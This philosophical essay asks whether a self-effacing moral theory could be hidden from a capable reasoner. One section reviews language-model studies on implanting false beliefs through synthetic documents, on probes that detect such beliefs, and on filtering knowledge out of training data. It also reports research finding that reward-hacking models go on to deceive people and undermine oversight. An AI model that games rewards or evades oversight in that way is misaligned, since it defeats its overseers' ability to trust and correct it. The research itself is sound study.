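# Can a self-effacing moral theory stay hidden from a highly capable reasoner?

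## Theories that tell people not to believe them

Some moral theories may imply that people ought to believe a different theory, because the world goes better when they do. Philosophers call such theories self-effacing. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, allowed in *The Methods of Ethics* that a utilitarian might reasonably want mankind in general to reject some utilitarian conclusions. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, treats this passage as the classic statement of the issue. The modern discussion starts from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, where later writers found the term and many of their examples.

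If a theory recommends that people believe something else, somebody has to bring about that belief, and it has to last. It might last easily in a person who never thinks about ethics. It is less clear that it would last in an agent that reasons carefully, reads moral philosophy and can find out how it got its beliefs. How hard it would be to make the belief last depends on exactly what people have to give up, and philosophers have given more than one answer to that.

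### Criterion and procedure

A moral theory can supply both a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right or wrong, and a *decision procedure*, which is a way of deciding what to do. The two may differ. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the criterion for a good stock investment is its total return, but an investor who hunts for the shares with the highest return may do worse than one who buys an index fund and leaves it alone. The best way to meet the criterion may therefore be to think about it very little.

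Utilitarians have long distinguished what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. Jeremy Bentham did not expect anyone to calculate pleasures and pains before every moral judgment, and Sidgwick denied that people must always consciously aim at the end that supplies the criterion of rightness. R. Eugene Bales made the general argument in 1971. Smart and Williams (1973) summarise it in *Utilitarianism For and Against* as the claim that whether act utilitarianism works as a method of making decisions has no bearing on how well it explains what makes right acts right.

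Nearly all this discussion centres on act consequentialism (C), the view that agents ought to do whatever produces the best outcome. C applies to anything that can make outcomes better or worse, and Parfit's examples include desires, beliefs, emotions, the climate and the colour of people's eyes. Believing C also has effects, so C implies that this belief should be judged by them too.

Parfit uses theft as an example. On some versions of C, stealing is bad only when it makes the outcome worse. But the outcome might be best if people were strongly disposed not to steal, believed that stealing is wrong in itself, and felt remorse if they stole. C would then imply both that people should hold this belief about stealing and that the belief is false. M stands for the moral theory that C recommends in place of C. Parfit expected M to be an improved version of ordinary morality that would, for instance,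 require the rich to give much more, perhaps a quarter or even half of their income every year.

Eggleston argues that a theory can recommend beliefs it counts as false without being inconsistent. It would be inconsistent only if it recommended them as true. Instead, it recommends them because holding them has good effects, which false beliefs can have.

Venkatesh's *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?* (2021) defines a theory T as self-effacing for an agent A if and only if T implies that A ought not to accept T. To accept a theory here is, broadly, to be disposed to use it in one's practical reasoning. Act-consequentialism is therefore self-effacing for A if and only if A's not accepting it would produce the best outcome, which is a question of fact.

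People normally can't drop a theory at will, just as they can't decide to believe that the earth is flat. Eggleston therefore reads the "ought not" as a requirement on acts, so that T requires someone, possibly A, to do things that will cause A to stop subscribing to T. Schools can change beliefs this way on a large scale, and people change their own when they go to church or to a therapist in order to see things differently.

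### How much has to be out of sight

Discussions of "indirect" consequentialism conflate several conditions an agent might be in. The agent may act from motives other than consequentialist ones, may not accept the theory, may not believe it, or may never think of it.

Parfit's character Clare is a consequentialist. She can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she chooses her child because she loves him. She believes this is wrong. But she also believes it would be wrong to rid herself of this love, because it belongs to one of the best sets of motives she could have, so she does not think she is a bad person. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. The case does not require Clare to be ignorant of anything, so Venkatesh does not count such cases as self-effacement. Venkatesh adds that any plausible moral theory will probably recommend, in some circumstances,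 that people act on motives other than the theory.

Failing to accept C goes further, but it need not involve ignorance either. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes a competitive tennis player who learns from a professional that his obsession with winning is spoiling his play. He trains himself to care about the game for its own sake and plays better. He would have given up the experiment if his play had not improved, and he does not need to hide from himself that he wants to win. Railton's other example is Juan, a devoted husband who looks after his wife because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better for having marriages like his, and that people who try to save it single-handedly burn out. Railton calls such an agent a sophisticated consequentialist, someone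 committed to living the life that does the most good but with no fixed commitment to any way of making decisions.

Whether Juan accepts C is debatable. He does not reason from it day to day, but he would change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible, and that looks like a disposition to use C. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* points out that much depends on whether accepting a theory involves consciously trying to use it. In *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, Chappell (2017) draws on Railton to construct a purer case, Sophie, who is a hedonist about her own life. Her hedonism never moves her directly. It reshapes her desires in the background when they stop serving her happiness, and she then acts on those desires. She may still identify with the hedonism when she reflects, and she could presumably state it if asked.

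An agent might believe C in the same detached way and have no disposition to deliberate from it. C could then be self-effacing in Venkatesh's sense without being hidden from anyone, so his definition alone doesn't raise the problem of hiding. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, distinguishes indirect theories from esoteric ones, and secrecy begins with the esoteric ones. Indirect theories recommend that people sometimes deliberate by principles other than the fundamental ones. R. M. Hare's "two-level" utilitarianism, with its intuitive rules for ordinary use, is an example, and a Kantian who consults a list of duties instead of the categorical imperative does much the same. All these people remain justified in believing the true theory, whereas an esoteric theory implies that some people ought not to believe it.

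Concealment therefore becomes an issue only when a theory tells people not to believe it, and even then the need for it depends on how strong the evidence for the theory is. A person can understand C without believing it, as a Kantian who lectures on utilitarianism does. If the case for C is weak, she can look at all of it and stay unconvinced, so nobody has to hide anything. If the case is strong, someone who weighs it well will tend to believe C, and her belief in M is safe only while she does not meet the arguments or cannot appreciate their force. Knowing how she came to believe M could also undermine that belief, and Parfit thought that people who had moved themselves from C to M would have to forget how and why they did so.

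Railton also gives an example of the most extreme condition, in which C is absent altogether. He imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not employ a Kantian morality. Consequentialists in that world would have reason to convert, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory and prevent its resurgence. After such an erasure, even a lecture on why C is mistaken would reveal C to its audience.

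Many defences of indirect consequentialism concern agents like Clare and Juan, who already know the theory and accept it. There is a practical reason not to go further and defend giving up the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who keep consequentialism as their criterion can use it to choose among decision procedures and to revise them when circumstances change. Someone who no longer believes the theory can't use it this way.

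### Everyone, or only some

If C implied that nobody should believe it, C would be wholly self-effacing. If it implied that a few people should believe it and most should not, it would be, in Parfit's words, partly self-effacing and partly esoteric, and the few would have to refrain from enlightening the rest. Eggleston defines the terms a little differently. He calls a theory esoteric if in some circumstances it requires *some* agent not to subscribe to it, and self-effacing only if in some circumstances it requires this of *every* agent, so self-effacing theories are a subset of esoteric ones. Venkatesh's definition, which is relative to an agent, covers both cases and allows C to be self-effacing for a group but not for each member.

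Parfit doubted that C would efface itself completely. If nobody believed C, nobody would have C's reason to revise M when M stopped doing good, even if M had begun to raise the chances of a nuclear war. He thought that, as a precaution, a few people should continue to believe C and keep convincing evidence of what had happened. Bernard Williams criticized the esoteric version as "Government House" consequentialism because it treats the majority like the natives of a colony. But the few believers in Parfit's proposal would need no special status, and they would do nothing as long as M kept doing good.

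A few remaining believers make C easier to find, because an archive meant to convince people of C remains too. If no believers are left, an agent has to think of C afresh or work from whatever traces remain.

### What to believe and what to bring about

Parfit, following Williams, separates whether people ought morally to try to believe a self-effacing theory from whether they ought to believe it "intellectually or in truth-seeking terms", as the true or best justified theory. Chappell similarly distinguishes "What should I believe?" from "What should I bring it about that I believe?" Norms of belief settle the first question and norms of action settle the second, and a person may have every reason to acquire a belief that the evidence does not support.

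Confusing whether a theory is true with whether believing it has good effects produces bad arguments. Williams reasoned that if utilitarianism is true, it is better, on plausible assumptions, that people not believe it, and that if it is false, it is certainly better that they not believe it, so it is better either way. Eggleston objects that "better" means having better effects in the first premise and being more correct in the second. Neither meaning, used throughout, lets both premises support the conclusion.

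The same distinction makes hiding harder. If C recommends believing M, that gives people a reason to make themselves believe M, but no evidence that M is true. Parfit compares this to a false theory that told people to believe the earth is flat, which would not support the claim that it is flat. Even if C is true, and people ought to make themselves believe that some act is wrong, it does not follow that the act is wrong. An agent that holds M and asks only what the evidence supports therefore cannot treat the benefits of holding M as support for it. The better the agent separates whether M is true from whether believing M is beneficial, the less those benefits help to sustain its belief.

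Some philosophers deny that a moral theory can be true and still tell people not to believe it. John Rawls proposed a publicity condition, which requires an acceptable moral theory to be one that everyone ought to accept and publicly acknowledge to one another. Parfit left the matter open. He thought that if morality is a social product, the condition may hold, and then no acceptable moral theory is self-effacing, but that if a moral theory can be straightforwardly true, a self-effacing one can be true as well. Railton objects that the condition begs the question against consequentialism, because it exempts the acts of adopting and spreading a moral theory from assessment by their consequences.

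Cholbi concedes that a theory can be true even if some people ought not to embrace it. He objects that an esoteric theory cannot justify the burdens it places on those people. A moral theory implies that some allocation of benefits and burdens is justified, and he thinks this depends in part on what the person who carries a burden could accept from her own point of view. An esoteric theory cannot offer her that justification. Because he also thinks the parts of a moral theory must be accepted or rejected together, he concludes that the whole theory must be open to scrutiny. If he is right, C's need for secrecy is a reason to reject C. The secrecy could still succeed, since people can hide an unjustified theory as well as a justified one, and an agent can come to believe either.

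### Satan's interference

The problem remains even if we reject C. Parfit imagines that Satan exists and God does not. Satan cannot change which moral theory is best, but he knows which one is, and he makes belief in it have bad effects by the theory's own standard. If the best theory is utilitarianism, he ensures that everyone is worse off when people believe it. If it forbids deceit, coercion and injustice, he makes its believers more deceitful, coercive and unjust, whatever they intend.

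Parfit wanted to show that such effects cast no doubt on the theory. Venkatesh uses a variant to show how far self-effacement extends. In it, Satan credibly threatens enormous suffering if certain people accept a certain theory. Consequentialists are not alone in thinking that people should avert disasters, so whichever plausible theory he targets will imply that these people ought to do what it takes not to accept it.

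A strict Kantian might answer that no disaster could justify corrupting one's own moral beliefs. For that reader, Eggleston offers a case in which an agent must either tell a lie that Kant's theory forbids or do something that, as a side effect, makes every rational being stop subscribing to the theory. Since the lie is forbidden, Kant's theory requires the other act. Only theories that rank their own survival above every other duty escape this argument, and Eggleston thinks that ranking is unreasonable. He admits that such situations are unlikely to arise. They leave it uncertain how often a theory will be self-effacing in practice, but they show that a believer in almost any theory could have a reason to hide it.

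### What staying hidden would require

C can stay hidden from a capable reasoner only if the reasoner has no way to get from M to C. One way is by argument, since a believer in M may ask why stealing is wrong and why the rule has the exceptions it does. Somebody chose M because believing it has good results, so an agent that looks for a pattern in M may well find one that points towards outcomes, even if nobody has ever mentioned C to it.

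A highly capable reasoner may also learn of a self-effacing theory by reading about it. Sidgwick thought it expedient that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric", but he published this view in a book that went through seven editions. Parfit also published his account of how consequentialism (C) might be replaced by a morality that has better effects when people believe it.

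The agent may also learn where its own beliefs came from. It believes M because someone who believed C expected M to have the best results. If it discovers this, it learns what C is and that the people who gave it M did not think M was true. Closing one of these routes does little to close the others. An agent without a library can still reach C by argument, and an agent that no argument has persuaded can still find a record of its own education.

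## Installing a different moral belief and concealing the process

Suppose some people believe C and have concluded that the world would go better if they believed M instead. Parfit thought they would find it hard to change their own minds, because the good effects of believing M give them no reason to doubt C.

In his essay "Deciding to Believe", Bernard Williams explained why nobody can acquire a belief by an act of will. To believe something is to take it to be true. If a woman could acquire beliefs simply by deciding to, she would know that she could acquire them whether or not they were true, and it is hard to see how she could then regard the result as a belief at all. Williams allowed that people might get themselves to believe things indirectly, through hypnosis or drugs for example, but he thought they would tend to have to change more and more of their other beliefs. He gives the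 example of a father who wants to believe that his son, who has almost certainly drowned at sea, is still alive. The father cannot lose only the belief that his son is dead. He also has to lose the other beliefs that imply it, and then whatever supports those.

### Parfit's procedure

Parfit imagines hypnotists changing the moral beliefs of everyone now alive, who would then bring up the next generation differently. People would have to forget how and why they acquired their new beliefs, and the process would have to stay hidden from future historians.

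In this procedure, hypnosis is for adults who already believe C and must forget it. Their children have never believed C, so a different upbringing is enough for them. Historians threaten the concealment for both generations, because an accurate history would reveal where M came from.

Williams claimed that a theory that nobody still believed would no longer be effective. Parfit replied that C would still have two lasting effects. People would hold M because they had once believed C, and the outcome would be as good as possible because they held M. On his view, the procedure could therefore succeed completely and leave nobody who believed C.

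### Practical equilibrium

Nobody would need hypnosis to adopt a moral belief if its good effects counted as a reason to accept it. In *Practical Equilibrium*, Eggleston (2010) defends a method that gives such effects some weight. He starts from reflective equilibrium, which Rawls made the standard method, in which a person adjusts her moral theory and her considered judgements about cases until the two are consistent. Eggleston adds a second way for a theory to fit a judgement. Instead of entailing the judgement, the theory may approve of it by implying that it is morally good for her to hold the judgement.

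Eggleston's main example is the punishment of innocent people. Act utilitarianism implies that this is occasionally right, and most people think it never is. Under reflective equilibrium, this conflict counts against utilitarianism. But if people generally thought such punishment was sometimes justified, they would fear for themselves and their families, both because officials might misjudge the benefits and because the benefits would, in rare cases, be real. By utilitarian standards, it is therefore good that people believe punishing the innocent is never justified, even though utilitarianism implies that this belief is false. Eggleston counts this as harmony between theory and judgement.

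Eggleston argues that anyone who makes moral judgements is implicitly committed to the claims that the judgements are true and that it is good for someone like her to hold them. He thinks a theory deserves credit for agreeing with the second claim even when it denies the first. He cites William Godwin, who held that he ought to rescue an archbishop and leave his own father in danger, but added that if he rescued his father, everyone would admit that he had his heart in the right place. Some non-consequentialists could use the method too. A deontologist whose principles are too intricate for most people might approve of those people's simpler intuitions. Eggleston concedes that Kant's theory could not use it, because it seems to forbid people to cultivate false beliefs in themselves.

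However, practical equilibrium does not help anyone who wants to install M. The method credits the theory that approves of the judgement, which here is C. A person brought up on M who adopted the method would lose a standard objection to C, that it contradicts her firm beliefs about theft or punishment. She would be closer to accepting C but would not have to accept it, since Eggleston also expects her to find a theory compelling on other grounds. The method also does not call for secrecy, because Eggleston's agent can openly affirm both her theory and the intuitions that conflict with it.

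Williams thought such a combination was "not stable under reflection". Eggleston partly agrees, observing that people who notice inconsistencies in their thinking tend to resolve them when they can. An agent that reflects more than most people would presumably resolve more of them.

### What there is to conceal

For the installed moral belief M to replace the self-effacing theory C, rather than be held alongside it, the agent must not learn too much about C's content, the evidence for C, or the origin of M.

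The content of C is hard to hide because C can be stated in one sentence and parts of it appear wherever people compare outcomes. The evidence for C includes arguments and cases in which following M does harm that is hard to explain using M.

In Parfit's procedure, hypnosis removes people's belief in C, and they forget how they came to believe M. The procedure does nothing about the books in which anyone could still read about C.

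Nobody has tried any of this on a society, but researchers have tried similar things on language models. A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text. Developers can then alter it by *finetuning*, a much shorter round of training. Finetuning resembles Parfit's hypnosis because it acts on a model that has already absorbed the contrary view, while removing texts before pretraining resembles bringing up the next generation differently. Most of the experiments concern facts, so they are only indirect evidence about morality, but they do measure how deeply training can install a belief.

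### False facts in language models

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, by default one at a time. They sorted the facts into four levels by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Grade | Example of an implanted fact | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
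| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The simplest was to place persuasive instructions before the conversation. Another model wrote 20 sets of these, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second, direct editing, alters the weights that link a subject to an attribute. The third was synthetic document finetuning. For each fact, the researchers prepared a description of several paragraphs of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then wrote tens of thousands of documents set in that world, including news articles, academic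 papers and textbook passages. The researchers finetuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and cost roughly $80 per fact.

To test whether models would use a belief and not just repeat it, Slocum and colleagues gave them tasks where it was relevant. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, had to write software for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Models finetuned on documents used the false fact in such tasks, and so did models that had it in their instructions. Direct editing mostly failed. A false belief about gravity changed one model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish,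 Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much less well when the model had to reason from it. Anyone installing M would need the model to reason from M, because a moral belief has to guide action in situations the documents don't cover. The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference.

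The researchers then challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the fact over four turns and point out the contradictions it led to. Models kept the beliefs they got from synthetic documents, except in the least plausible cases, and often defended them with details from the documents. They tended to abandon beliefs that came from instructions, so the instructions had apparently changed a model's answers without changing what it took to be true.

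Giving the model more time to think did not consistently weaken its false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested six of the false facts on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse more rigorously, or to imagine that it had a full working day, and they also forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. The model changed sides mid-reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

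The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, about two pages of text, because the model only repeated itself beyond that point. A philosopher would write far more than that on the foundations of ethics. The researchers also suspect that current training gives models no incentive to question their deeply held beliefs, though they note that future training might. The result is therefore good evidence that a belief can survive a little extra thought, but weak evidence about whether it would survive in an agent that is good at examining its own beliefs.

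### Inside the model

A model could behave as if it believed something while representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and sort statements into true and false. They trained the first set of probes on 200 general-knowledge questions. These probes mostly classed the implanted false statements as true and the true statements they had replaced as false, again except for the most egregious implanted facts. But facts that a model had only read in its instructions also passed this test, so passing it is weak evidence of belief.

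A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained new probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted falsehoods, and tested them on a held-out topic. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of those dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. An implanted belief can therefore be internally indistinguishable from knowledge, at least to this kind of probe, if nothing the model has learned strongly contradicts it.

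A model may believe an implanted fact even if a probe can pick it out. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference instead of disbelief. Still, the researchers worry that an intelligent model that knew about the method could use such traces to work out which of its beliefs were false.

Implanting egregiously false facts was the clear failure. One model applied the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More generally, the probability that a model assigned to the false answer before training was a good predictor of how well the implant would work. Plausible facts took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while adding documents still improved the results for egregious ones at 40,000.

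M would be a fairly favourable case by this standard, because it stays close to ordinary morality and most of a model's training text already treats theft as wrong. The demanding parts of M, such as a duty to give away half of one's income, would probably be harder to install, as would any claim in M that conflicts with something else the agent knows well.

### Stronger models

Researchers don't yet know whether beliefs become harder to install as models improve. Slocum and colleagues finetuned several families of models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on synthetic documents asserting false facts. Larger models believed these facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. The researchers also finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using synthetic conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents. The largest of these, the most capable model they tested, adopted the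 beliefs especially well. They attribute this to larger models generalising better from a small amount of finetuning.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, expect that installing beliefs could get harder. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact a user placed between special markers in the prompt, without retraining for each one. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, with each document preceded by its own fact between the markers. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen, and counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

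These beliefs were shallower than those from finetuning on a single fact. The model gave them up more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed, and it did worse on questions that assumed the true fact. An extra stage of training that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the rates on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that this stage may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt. They also read the model's internal states while it answered and found no sign that it represented the facts as false.

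They worry that stronger models have firmer prior beliefs, more insight into their own states and more capacity to notice that a fact conflicts with what they know. They did not test this, since their models had only 7 to 27 billion parameters. The measurements by Slocum and colleagues are evidence against the worry and deserve more weight within the range they cover. But they cover greater size much better than greater skill at reflection, and the worry is mainly about reflection. A claim that looks subtle to one model may also look egregious to another that knows more about the subject.

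Sutradhar and Roger also found a side effect when they asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and some places the two had invented, were real or fictional. Models finetuned on documents about a single false fact had lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model that was given its facts in the prompt had kept most of it. Installing one false belief can therefore disturb a model's judgement about unrelated things, which is close to what Williams expected of the bereaved father.

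### Values and moral opinions

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test moral beliefs and that they implanted isolated facts rather than larger, connected systems of belief. Both limits apply to M, which is normative and a system. *Social Priors* (2026) lists three families of belief that researchers have mostly used synthetic documents to implant: facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation, and claims about how AI systems behave. A belief about what makes acts right or wrong belongs to none of them. Developers have also tried to instil values, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites several studies that mixed synthetic documents into earlier stages of training to do so. But a model can come to act on a value without holding any theory about why it matters.

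*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) comes closest to testing a moral opinion. The opinion was about reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. For instance, a program might quit before any test can fail it. Earlier research found that models which learn to do this in training often start to misbehave in unrelated ways, and may deceive people or undermine oversight. It also found that this does not happen if the instructions during training describe the exploit as acceptable. Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief installed before this training would give the same protection.

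Jose and Stastny finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair flaws. The model appeared to adopt this opinion. It expressed the opinion when asked, applied it to related tasks, and kept it through self-criticism, hostile instructions and debate. It also judged its own reward hacking more favourably. They then trained the model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time.

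The installed opinion did not protect against bad behaviour. On a combined measure of such behaviour, where higher is worse, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across training runs, while models that learned to cheat without that training scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Instructions that called the exploit acceptable did protect the ordinary model. The documents changed the model's stated view of reward hacking but did not weaken the link between reward hacking and bad conduct that it had presumably learned in pretraining. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened this link.

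In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as favouring consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The original model did not make this connection, and learning to cheat did not change how often it gave consequentialist reasons. When the model was trained on the documents before learning to cheat, it gave such reasons considerably more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association that shapes later learning, but do not easily override an existing one. They mention the difference in scale as a possible cause, since pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

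Installing M would involve overriding what the agent has already learned as well as adding a new belief. People constantly explain that stealing is wrong because it does harm, and an agent that has read them will have learned that connection. Documents that call theft wrong in itself might change the agent's stated view but leave the older explanation in place, where it could still influence how the agent judges new cases. The usual tests of belief would not reveal this, because the model in this study passed them.

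Jose and Stastny acknowledge that their study has limits. They used one model and one training environment, and larger or better-designed sets of documents might do more. Reward hacking may also be tied unusually closely to bad behaviour in the texts that models learn from. The documents defended reward hacking by its usefulness to developers, so the opinion rested partly on a factual claim. However, a study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, which Jose and Stastny report, suggests that the problem is not limited to this case. Training on documents about good behaviour raised scores in settings similar to the documents, but the gains often disappeared in more realistic settings or after further training.

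Installing one value may also install others. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports experiments in which training a model to express one value could make another appear about as often. An agent trained to follow M may therefore end up with a somewhat different morality, and C does not guarantee that this other morality has good effects.

### Keeping the theory out of the training data

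Finetuning leaves the earlier knowledge in place, so other researchers have tried to prevent models from acquiring it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. The resulting models knew little about the subject but were otherwise as capable as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted learning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

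Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medicine than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective: the resulting model was about as good as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for attempts to keep a capable agent ignorant.

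Some knowledge gets through filtering anyway. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short quotations in them. *DETER* (2026) points out that a filter can only estimate which texts will teach a subject, so a model may still learn it from what remains. *DETER* therefore adds training steps that actively work against learning the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead confines a subject to one part of the model and then deletes that part. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this made biology about as hard to relearn as strict filtering did, but relearning took only 350 steps in both cases.

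A model can also infer what a filter has removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities could identify the unnamed one as Paris. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could define the function that connected them. They did this without seeing the examples again or writing out any reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea to explaining examples using facts from earlier in training. An agent might infer the principle behind the rules of M in the same way.

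Ignorance of this kind also ends as soon as someone supplies the missing text. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology abstracts and questions about them, the models answered well. So a filtered agent that can search a library is in much the same position as an unfiltered one.

C may be a poor target for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering works for scientific knowledge but has given disappointing results against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. They suggest that it can keep out precise facts found in a few documents, but not general tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge, such as alignment with a set of principles. Sidgwick's and Parfit's books are easy to find and remove, but the habit of asking which option does more good is harder to filter out because it also appears in medicine, economics, public budgeting and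 everyday advice.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to combine ignorance with false belief, as Parfit's procedure would over two generations. They had a model introduce errors into texts on the removed subject, then added these texts to the training data of filtered models. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect that the false texts taught the models enough about biology to guess well, and that the texts didn't form a coherent set of beliefs because each was rewritten separately. Slocum and colleagues derived all the documents for a fact from one description of an imaginary world, and found that keeping the documents consistent with that description strengthened the implanted beliefs. An installer of M would need a similarly consistent account of the moral world. That account would have to explain why harm matters, since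 M forbids many harmful acts, without suggesting that harm is all that matters.

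## Rediscovery through moral argument and reading

An agent that believes M will meet cases that whoever chose M's rules did not foresee. To deal with them, it needs some idea of what the rules are for, and it can look for one without knowing how it came to believe M. It can examine the rules, reason from general principles it already accepts, or read what other people have written and argue with them.

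### From the rules to their explanation

Sidgwick thought that people who follow ordinary morality are utilitarians without knowing it. In Book IV of *Methods of Ethics*, he argues that utility supports the exceptions people make to moral rules as well as the rules themselves. His argument depends on this close match, not just on the usefulness of honesty and courage, which hardly anyone denies. When a rule is vague, people ask what would follow from each reading of it, and when two rules conflict, they naturally decide by the consequences. Two people who read a rule differently will each defend their own reading as more useful, even if both think the rule self-evident.

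People also expect more of a virtue from those in positions where it is more useful. Sidgwick points out that they expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and do not expect complete candour from a diplomat who has secrets to keep. He takes other examples from the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart, who reported that South Sea islanders treated theft as a minor offence because they needed little labour to live. Stewart also reported that people condemned lending at interest where commerce was undeveloped and borrowers were usually desperate.

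Promise-keeping is a hard test for this claim, because moralists have been unusually confident about it. Suppose Anna has promised to lend Ben her van on Saturday. Most people would say she has to do it, and more firmly if Ben had cancelled a hire van because he was counting on hers. They would hesitate if Ben had lied to get the promise or threatened her, if her daughter fell ill on Saturday morning and had to get to hospital, or if Ben turned up drunk and was likely to kill himself on the road.

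Sidgwick has a utilitarian reason for each of these reactions. Breaking a promise does harm mainly by disappointing someone who relied on it and by making people less able to rely on each other, so Anna's duty is stronger once Ben has acted on her word. A man who breaks a pledge to give up drink that nobody else was counting on only sets a bad example. If people could count on promises they had extracted by fraud or force, they would have more reason to use fraud and force. When circumstances have changed a great deal, the expectations Anna would disappoint are no longer the ones her promise created. And if keeping the promise would injure Ben, it would no longer do him the good that made it worth keeping.

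The rule that promises ought to be kept does not settle such cases by itself. Sidgwick observes that conscientious people answer these questions differently, and that their initial confidence in the rule turns into perplexity once they consider the exceptions. For example, he finds no clear common-sense answer to whether Anna is released from her promise if Ben's lie was only one of several reasons she made it. A utilitarian can treat these questions as matters of degree, and ask how much Ben relied on the promise and how much harm would follow from keeping or breaking it. An agent that has to decide many such cases has a practical reason to want one measure instead of a growing list of exceptions.

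Sidgwick found this pattern in a morality that nobody designed. The pattern should be at least as clear in M, which people choose for the good effects of believing it. But M might forbid theft even in the rare cases where it would do good, because people who allowed themselves such exceptions would make too many. An agent that looked for the principle behind M might therefore find that rule consequentialism fits it better than C does. According to rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. The agent would then have explained M by its consequences but would still believe that the useful theft is wrong.

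An agent that had learned to justify rules by their results might not stop there. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a useful rule when breaking it would clearly do more good, and the agent would find this complaint hard to dismiss. Some rule consequentialists answer that they accept their theory because it matches their considered judgements about cases better than its rivals do, not because they have a prior commitment to maximising the good. An agent with firm beliefs about theft could give the same answer.

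Sidgwick did not claim that utility and common sense fit perfectly. If they did, he noted, adopting utilitarianism would make no practical difference. He also did not think that people had worked out their moral rules from the consequences. The further back he looked, the less people seemed to connect the rules with their consequences. Aristotle, for example, confined courage to dangers in war. Sidgwick's explanation is that each Greek's welfare depended heavily on a state that enemies often threatened, but he says this explanation lay quite beyond Aristotle's own reflection. So an exceptionally good reasoner who has no utilitarians to read can hold a rule all his life without finding the utilitarian explanation for it.

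A reasoner could also notice the pattern without accepting C. Adam Smith agreed with David Hume that people approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable. But he denied that people approve of them mainly because they see their usefulness, and thought that nature had fortunately adjusted our sentiments to our convenience. A believer in M could likewise regard M's usefulness as a welcome fact about it.

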